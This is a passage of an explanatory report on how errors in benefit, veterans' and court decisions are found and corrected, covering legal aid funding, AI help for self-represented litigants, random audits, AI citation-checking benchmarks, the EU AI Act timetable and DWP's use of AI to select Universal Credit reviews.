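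The number of such organisations depends heavily on funding. Owens and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, that low-income Americans get no help or too little help with 92 percent of their civil legal problems. Since 1996, Congress has barred organisations funded by the Corporation from bringing class actions, which are among the best tools for correcting a repeated error. In 2012, England and Wales cut legal aid for many housing and benefit cases. The number of offices doing this work then fell substantially, and parts of the country now have none.

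Commercial funders can pay for some lawsuits, but they need a share of a payout. A lawsuit that would restore a small monthly grant or correct a formula for the future may help many people without producing enough money to attract an investor. Funding agreements can also be open to legal challenge. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court decided that agreements giving the funder a percentage of the damages had to follow certain rules, and the many that did not were unenforceable.

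Ombudsmen, officials who investigate complaints about public bodies, charge nothing and do not require a lawyer. They can ask for internal records and look for patterns across many complaints, which helps them check decisions and correct similar cases. But they often cannot enforce their conclusions. In March 2024 Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman recommended compensation for women born in the 1950s because the government had been slow to tell them that their state pension age was rising. That December the government apologised for the delay but refused to pay.

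Campaign groups also choose cases that suit their priorities. South Africa's grant applicants had an economic policy institute and a social security campaign supporting them. An obscure fault affecting a few hundred people may interest nobody, particularly if those people don't know about each other.

### AI help for people without a lawyer

A chatbot has no such priorities, and it is available at any hour for little or no money. It can explain a letter, suggest what evidence to request and draft an appeal, which could help a person suspect an error, check for it and formally challenge it. Language models have improved quickly in tests of legal reasoning.

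Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that standard legal benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a chatbot will help someone without a lawyer. The benchmarks present the relevant facts in a sensible order, with a clear question. In practice, a lawyer does much of that preparation by listening to a long story, noticing what is missing and working out which facts matter, which Lou and Shin call "lawyering". They cite an experiment with a mock online court in which lay people and lawyers wrote claims from the same facts. The lay people reported the legally relevant details less effectively, and retired judges generally rated their claims lower without knowing who had written them.

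In an illustrative experiment, Lou and Shin gave three OpenAI models 100 multiple-choice law questions, then put typing errors in up to half the words or surrounded the questions with up to 60 irrelevant sentences about scenery. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed.

This is weak evidence about current chatbots, because the models were GPT-4o-mini and two small versions of GPT-4.1. Newer models may easily ignore typing errors and irrelevant details. Missing facts are a harder problem. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he earned A$13,000 last year and that the benefits agency says he owes A$2,600. He may not think to mention that he earned it all before he claimed benefits. A good adviser would ask when he earned it, but research cited by Lou and Shin found that models given incomplete instructions often assumed the missing details without saying so. A fair test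 would give models accounts written by real claimants and record whether they asked for the decisive fact.

Owens and colleagues studied 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI in real disputes. In 77 percent of them, the writer had used it to draft documents or letters. One landlord dropped a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that cited the law. A user facing eviction said ChatGPT had wrongly counted caregiver grants as income. It also kept reminding the user to contact a law firm that worked for free, which may have been the more valuable part of its help.

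The users' reported success varied with the opponent:

| Opponent | Accounts | Favourable outcome reported |
|---|---|---|
| Person without a lawyer | 18 | 50.0% |
| Company or other institution | 68 | 45.6% |
| The state | 16 | 31.3% |
| Person with a lawyer | 31 | 25.8% |

These figures can't establish that AI helped most when neither side had a lawyer, although that would fit Galanter's theory. The top row represents nine people out of 18 and the bottom row eight out of 31. Nobody checked the outcomes, and people may be more likely to post about a victory than a defeat. Across all the accounts that described a clear result, favourable results outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to one, which is hard to believe of any form of legal help.

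The type of dispute could also explain the pattern. Users reported favourable outcomes in 44.1 percent of housing accounts but only 17.2 percent of those about family matters, divorce or inheritance, where the other side may be more likely to hire a lawyer. Companies usually have lawyers too, yet users reported doing almost as well against them as against people without lawyers. A company may find it cheaper to waive a small charge than to argue. Cohen-Sasson found that American federal judges dismissed complaints with signs of AI writing more often than other complaints, though that comparison also has problems.

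Some users asked other people to check the advice, but the most useful readers were hard to reach. Posts in Reddit's legal forums received an average of 2.5 replies, most of which discussed the substance of the problem. Posts in its technology forums received an average of 38.4 replies, but only about one in nine discussed the substance.

Courts nevertheless expect self-represented people to check what AI gives them. In New York, a model rule that judges have been able to adopt since June 2026 requires anyone who uses AI in a filing, whether a lawyer or a self-represented person, to understand the tool's limitations, review the document carefully and make sure it contains no invented material. Williams (2026), who works for a New York appeal court, points out in *From Process to Evidence* that nobody has supplied the error rates users would need to judge when a tool is reliable.

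Some errors also can't be found by reading the document. A reader can look up an invented case because it is cited on the page. But if the chatbot left out the one decision that would have won the case, nothing in the draft shows that it is missing, and finding it means doing the legal research again. Williams makes this point about lawyers as well, but lawyers know how to do that research, while a self-represented person may have turned to the chatbot because they didn't know how.

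## Checks that do not depend on a complaint

Free lawyers, campaign groups and chatbots can usually help only after somebody has noticed a problem. Courts and agencies can also look for errors that nobody has reported. They can re-examine a random sample of decisions, run every filing through a citation checker, or adopt rules that require an agency to support its decision even if the affected person never replies.

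### How large a random audit has to be

A random audit fully re-examines decisions picked by chance, whether or not anyone complained. The sample has to include unchallenged decisions because they are usually the great majority, and appeal statistics do not directly measure how many of them are wrong. Based on those statistics, the share of Medicare Advantage denials that were wrong in 2024 could be anywhere from 9.3 to 97.8 percent.

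An audit could narrow that range considerably. Suppose an auditor reviewed 400 of the denials that nobody had appealed and found 30 percent of them wrong. At that rate, out of every 1,000 denials, about 266 of the 885 unappealed ones would be wrong. Adding the 93 that insurers reversed on appeal brings the total to about 36 percent of all denials, if all those reversals corrected mistakes.

The margin of error depends on the share found wrong (*p*) and the number of decisions examined (*n*). At the usual 95 percent level of confidence it is

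*1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).*

If an auditor examines 400 decisions and finds 10 percent wrong, the standard error is 0.015 and the margin of error is 0.029, or about 3 percentage points, so the true error rate is probably between 7 and 13 percent. The margin is almost the same whether the agency made 20,000 decisions or 20 million. At four hours per decision, the audit would take one person about a year. Halving the margin would require examining 1,600 decisions.

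A sample of 400 is much worse at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one decision in 200, there is a 13 percent chance that the sample will contain no examples of it. Even if it contains one or two, the auditor may take them for isolated slips. Small groups are also hard to assess. If 40 of the 400 decisions concern people with a particular disability, the margin of error for that group is about 9 points, so an auditor worried about that group should sample more of its cases.

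Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already audits benefit payments this way. According to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*, DWP sampled around 12,900 claims, or 0.05 percent of the total. Staff check the department's records, then contact the claimants and ask for evidence such as tenancy agreements. That contact is important because an auditor who read only the bank data behind a South African grant refusal would repeat the original mistake.

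The department also uses random samples of people receiving a benefit to estimate how many get less than they are eligible for, as DWP's *Background information and methodology note* explains. These samples cannot include anyone who was wrongly refused the benefit, so finding those errors would take a separate sample of refusals.

### The veterans' board that found itself 94 percent accurate

An audit with a good sample can still mislead if it defines error poorly. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides veterans' appeals over disability pay and other benefits, set up a quality review programme in 1998. A team of experienced lawyers read the draft decisions in a random 5 percent of cases. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the Board issued the decision.

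Random selection made the programme easy to evaluate, because the reviewed cases should have differed from the others only in being reviewed. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2020) used data on more than 500,000 of the Board's cases and found that the reviewed cases fared no better than the others. A companion study by Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

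For over a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that its decisions were between 91 and 95 percent accurate. But when veterans appealed decisions that the review team had passed as free of error, the independent veterans' court sent the case back nearly three-quarters of the time, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019).

The Board can have a high accuracy rate even when most appeals succeed. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions and gets 60 of them wrong. If those 60 veterans appeal, along with 10 whose decisions were correct, the court will rightly send back 86 percent of the appeals, even though the Board was right 94 percent of the time. Shavell's model predicts that people with wrong decisions will be more likely to appeal. But it can't explain why the court sent back so many decisions that the Board's own reviewers had approved.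 If the reviewers had been catching the errors, few would have been left in those cases.

The reviewers looked for a much narrower range of errors than the court did. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) presented the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) findings on the programme to Congress. Reviewers reported only errors they considered "undebatable", and most of the team and its chief had to agree on each one. Even then, the judge could leave the error uncorrected. The court sent back about 80 percent of the decisions it reviewed over three years, often because the Board had not adequately explained its findings.

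A badly explained refusal may still be the right result, so the court's figure probably overstates how many veterans lost money they were owed, while the Board's figure probably understates it. The Board was reviewing about 137 cases a month under its old appeal system and 164 under the new one, enough for a monthly margin of error of about 5 points. A larger sample would not have fixed the understatement, because it would only have measured undebatable errors more precisely.

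The Board also had an incentive to keep the definition narrow, because its accuracy rate was a performance measure that could affect its funding, and every additional error the reviewers reported would have lowered that rate. Ho and colleagues concluded that meeting the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. David Ames, one of the researchers, had run the review office and said it had wasted some of the Board's best lawyers on "an essentially arbitrary number".

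The Board now requires judges to answer each error report in writing, and says they rejected only 0.35 percent of the reports between October 2023 and April 2024. Still, GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals* listed all four of its recommendations as open in November 2025. The Board had refused one of them, a study of whether its judges decide cases consistently, because it thought the study could threaten their independence.

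An auditor from outside the agency would have less reason to define errors in a way that flatters the agency, but would need access to the files and permission to contact the people concerned. The auditor should publish that definition and the sample size, which the Nevada County prosecutors did not do when they reviewed their own briefs.

### Software that checks citations

Citations are easier to audit than benefit decisions because an auditor can usually check them against a published court ruling. Software could check every citation in every filing, including motions that nobody opposes.

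In June 2026 Liu and colleagues at Princeton published a test of how well AI systems do this. It contains 1,300 short excerpts. A thousand come from briefs filed in federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers put errors into half of these. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a case decided, which the researchers checked by hand. The errors are of five types:

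- a case that does not exist;
- a case name attached to the reference for a different case;
- a wrong page number;
- a quotation with one or two words changed;
- a real case cited for something the court did not decide.

The researchers tested the systems on 390 of the excerpts. Most systems could search CourtListener and the web, with a limit of 30 steps per excerpt. Recall is the share of errors that a system found, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct.

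| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, with search tools | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 with search tools missed about one in six errors, but 59% of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors.

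Most filings contain far fewer errors than these excerpts, so precision would be lower. If the same citations had contained a tenth as many errors, GPT-5 would have raised about 4 correct flags and at least 59 false ones for every 100 flags it raised in the test, so roughly 15 out of 16 would be false. The same calculation for Claude Code gives about 8 correct flags and 24 false ones.

False flags are tolerable if somebody checks them before acting. A court clerk with a commercial database could look up 100 flagged cases in two and a half hours, at a minute and a half each. If a judge instead ordered every flagged litigant to explain themselves, most of them would have done nothing wrong. The precision figures may be slightly too low, because the systems found more than ten real mistakes by lawyers in the original briefs.

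How often the models found an error depended heavily on its type. All but one of the models with search tools found more than 80 percent of the non-existent cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 also found 95.2 percent of the altered quotations and 83.2 percent of the misrepresented cases, but only 52.8 percent of the wrong page numbers.

### What a free checker cannot read

GPT-5 did badly on page numbers partly because the official ones often come from commercial publishers, and free databases leave them out. About a fifth of the court opinions the systems retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

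American court opinions are in the public domain, but the gaps in CourtListener and the price of commercial databases limit both software and people. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and CourtListener doesn't show whether a later court has overruled a decision. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker Google model, wrongly flagged about two-thirds.

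A law firm can check a flagged citation in a minute because it already pays for a legal database, but a self-represented litigant may have to pay for a search, leave out a case that is real, or cite it without knowing whether it exists.

In Canada the same litigant could look the case up on CanLII. But a free automated checker couldn't do it for them, because CanLII does not let AI agents use its collection, according to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

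OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the test, and these would probably score higher and may also handle whole briefs better. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5 percent of the excerpts, which typically had two citations, whereas the longest brief had more than 1,000. But a better model still cannot read a decision behind a paywall, so free access to case law would improve every checker.

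Courts could also use software to look for other errors in unopposed cases. Liu and colleagues mention a tool, developed by Stanford and Los Angeles County, that screens default judgments for defects.

### Reasons, and what silence should mean

Some errors would be found sooner if agencies had to do more before acting, such as naming in a refusal letter the record behind the decision and the system that processed it. South Africa's grant agency could tell the woman in the earlier example that a program had counted a R700 deposit on a certain date as her income, so that she would know which receipt to look for.

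Such a letter is easy to produce when a program applies fixed rules, because the program already has the record. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of weak signals, and an accurate list of them might not help the reader much. Agencies also worry that dishonest claimants will learn from detailed reasons what to hide. That is a fair objection to publishing every sign of fraud, but it is weak grounds for refusing to tell people which of their own bank deposits counted against them.

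Explaining a decision in a letter doesn't help someone who never opens it. A rule against treating silence as evidence of wrongdoing would protect that person. The agency could still pause a payment it was unable to verify, but it would need evidence before it recorded fraud or added a penalty. Michigan's MiDAS system did both without evidence. Following the rule would take more staff time, and some people who committed fraud would escape a penalty by ignoring their post.

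Courts could apply a similar rule to debt claims by requiring proof of the balance and of delivery of the papers before every default judgment. At ten minutes a file, 300 unopposed claims would take a judge 50 hours. Creditors would wait longer for money that most defendants may well owe.

### *Goldberg v. Kelly* and the price of waiting

*Goldberg v. Kelly* sets the strictest American rule about who must act first, requiring an agency to provide a hearing before it stops welfare payments. New York City had offered a full hearing only afterwards, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city by five votes to three. Justice Brennan reasoned that an eligible person who loses welfare during a dispute may have nothing to live on while waiting.

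The majority accepted that this would cost money. Some people would receive payments they were not entitled to, and the city could probably never recover the money because people on welfare have few assets.

Suppose an agency decides to stop payments of $600 a month to 1,000 people, and 30 percent of those decisions are wrong. If everyone asks for a hearing and hearings take two months, the agency pays out $1.2 million in the meantime, about $360,000 of it to people who were entitled to it and $840,000 to people who were not. If hearings took two weeks, the amount paid to people who were not entitled to it would fall to roughly $200,000. The rule therefore gives the agency a reason to hold hearings quickly, whereas an agency that stops payments before the hearing saves money by delaying it.

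Continuing payments until the hearing also changes who appeals. Someone who expects to lose still gains two months of payments by asking for a hearing, so appeals no longer come mainly from people with good cases. An agency can discourage this by reclaiming the money from those who lose, but that will also deter some people who would have won. Justice Black predicted in his dissent that if agencies found it hard to stop payments, they would investigate applicants for longer before starting them, which would hurt new claimants.

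According to Ames and colleagues, *Goldberg* assumed that agencies would decide more accurately if people had the kind of rights they have in court. In their view, agencies that decide cases in bulk are still not accurate enough, and neither court-ordered procedure nor internal management will fix this alone. Their findings suggest that a right to a hearing improves few decisions if most people never ask for one, but do not show that hearings are useless.

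### Who loses when the evidence is unclear

The burden of proof determines who loses when nobody can establish the facts. Suppose the evidence in 1,000 files is so evenly balanced that half the claimants are probably entitled to the money. The agency wrongly refuses about 500 people if claimants bear the burden, and wrongly pays about 500 if it bears the burden itself. Changing who bears the burden doesn't reduce the number of mistakes unless it prompts somebody to find better evidence.

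The agency can often get the evidence more easily than the recipient can. It can order an employer to supply payroll records, whereas Robodebt left recipients to find payslips that might be years old. Returning the burden of proof to the agency would reduce and delay debt demands, including valid ones. In criminal cases, the presumption that computers work properly similarly puts a burden on the defendant, who has to find the first sign of a fault.

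Under US law, a veteran should win a claim if the evidence for and against it is roughly balanced. In *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), excerpted on FindLaw, the Supreme Court majority treated the Department of Veterans Affairs' view that the evidence was not balanced as mainly a finding of fact, which the veterans' court should overturn only for clear error. National Law Review reports that Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought Congress had wanted the veterans' court to look at the question afresh, because veterans' groups had complained that it deferred too much. After *Bufkin*, a veteran's protection depends heavily on how conscientiously the first officials apply the rule.

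### Reviewing everyone after one error

Requiring the agency to review all similar cases is the most direct way to complete the sixth step from error to correction. The work this takes depends on how easily the agency can tell which cases are similar.

DWP is now conducting such a review for carer's allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone with a disability. Its guidance on averaging fluctuating earnings was wrong for ten years. According to Benefits and Work's *DWP continues to persecute carers even as it begins overpayments review*, the department will re-examine more than 200,000 overpayment cases from April 2015 to September 2025 and expects about 25,000 people, or roughly one for every eight cases, to owe less or get money back. The work should take two years. Meanwhile, the department is still pursuing people in the affected group for debts it may later cancel. Suspending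 collection until it has reviewed each case would avoid this but make some valid debts harder to recover.

A review of similar cases can also get individual decisions wrong. After a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, DWP reviewed disability claims to find people who should have received more because they needed support to deal with other people. DWP's *PIP administrative exercise for MM completion report at 17 November 2025* shows that the department later changed around 390 of the review's decisions when it reconsidered them, and paid out about £2.8 million more, or roughly £7,200 per person. People need a way to challenge the result of a review, even when the agency started it.

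### What the EU AI Act requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act puts some of these duties into law. It classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide who can receive essential benefits, or when judges use it to research and apply the law. The European Commission's *AI Act* explains that the rules are needed because people often can't find out why an AI system reached a result, so an applicant for a public benefit may be unable to tell whether the decision was unfair.

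Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) lists risk management, data governance and human oversight among the duties for high-risk systems. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that, National Law Review reports, took effect on 27 July. It did so partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed the deadline for the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the current timetable.

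| Applies from | Duty or power |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring; staff who use AI need suitable training |
| 2 August 2026 | Systems that interact with people must disclose that they are AI; enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output as AI-generated |
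| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including those for benefits and courts |

In December 2026, a European benefit agency has to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, but the disclosure rule does not cover a program that scores their claims in the background. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that staff who work with AI systems still need training. That training could make some of them more sceptical of the systems' output.

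The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects them. That right depends on the postponed classification of high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little use before December 2027.

Even then, the Act would leave out much of the software in this report. Its definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging, MiDAS's logic trees and Horizon's accounts would probably fall outside the definition. Other European laws, including data protection law, may still apply to such programs.

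### Britain's test on Universal Credit

In Britain, which is outside the EU, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November. Universal Credit is the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The department says staff will make all the decisions.

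The model selects claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a person is getting the right amount. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that the department may suspect overpayment, underpayment or fraud. Claimants must send in evidence, and those who don't can have their payments suspended and eventually lose their claim. A claimant can challenge a decision to stop the money, but has no obvious way to challenge the selection or find out whether a model made it.

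Outsiders can check the programme's overall results. It had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) found that 20 percent of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, compared with the 24 percent the department had expected. According to the same report, the department had one machine-learning model in use and four others in development or testing.

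Researchers have also begun to ask claimants about the reviews. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 people who had been through one. Such interviews can reveal confusing letters or impossible deadlines, but claimants can't know why the department picked them.

Members of Parliament have learned little more. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals were upheld, and how the results differed by protected characteristics such as age, sex and disability. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures but stated that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation."

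That answer and the November report can both be true, because a Targeted Case Review is not formally a fraud investigation, though it can lead to one. But the answer does not settle whether a model was selecting people for reviews, or whether it selected some groups too often.

The department could settle much of this by publishing three numbers: the share of incorrect claims among those the model selects, among those its existing methods select, and among claims picked at random. If the model's share were 30 percent, it would be doing better than the existing methods' 20 percent, but 70 of every 100 people it picked would still face a review when their claims were correct. The random claims are also needed to test for bias. If staff have reviewed one group more often, the records will contain more errors from that group even if its members make no more mistakes than anyone else. A model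 trained on those records would pick that group's members even more often. The department's yearly random sample could supply a comparison without this problem.

### Whether software is easier to audit than officials

Caputo argues that AI could make government easier to oversee. He would require agencies to keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Courts would give more weight to an agency's decisions if the agency had audited the system against set standards. One evaluation can cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

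An auditor can run the same claim twice through a program that applies fixed rules, changing one detail, and see what difference it makes. One test with a made-up claimant who had worked for half the year would have exposed Robodebt's averaging error, without a sample of 400. An auditor cannot do this with an official, who remembers the first claim and may be in a different mood when deciding the second. The veterans' board will not study whether its judges decide alike.

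The advantage is smaller for systems that learn from data. Their developers may update them every few weeks, so an audit of the March version may not apply to the June version. Some language models give different answers to the same question, so an auditor has to run each test many times. A model may also be accurate on average but inaccurate for a small group that the test cases left out.

Access is a bigger obstacle, because software is easy to audit with the program, the data and a record of each version, but very hard without them. A claimant can at least question an official at a hearing. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth needed more than two years of litigation to get an order for records about nH Predict, and British MPs could not get basic results for DWP's models. Centralised decisions could become easier to audit than human ones if the law gave outside auditors this access, but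 they may be harder to audit without it.

The success of Caputo's proposal that courts defer to audits also depends on who conducts the audits. A court that deferred to the veterans' board's own quality review would have accepted a 94 percent accuracy rate and sent few cases back.

An audit of the program alone is not enough either, because errors also come from the input data and from what staff do with the result. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs examined an automated tool that gathered blood pressure readings for disability claims. Inspectors found inaccurate or inconsistent determinations in 16 of the 60 claims they read, or 27 percent, according to a summary on OrangeSlices AI. The tool's summary sheets had left out readings that staff needed, and staff still had to go through the evidence by hand. The inspectors found these problems by comparing the sheets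 with the veterans' medical records. A test of the software on made-up patients could easily have missed them.
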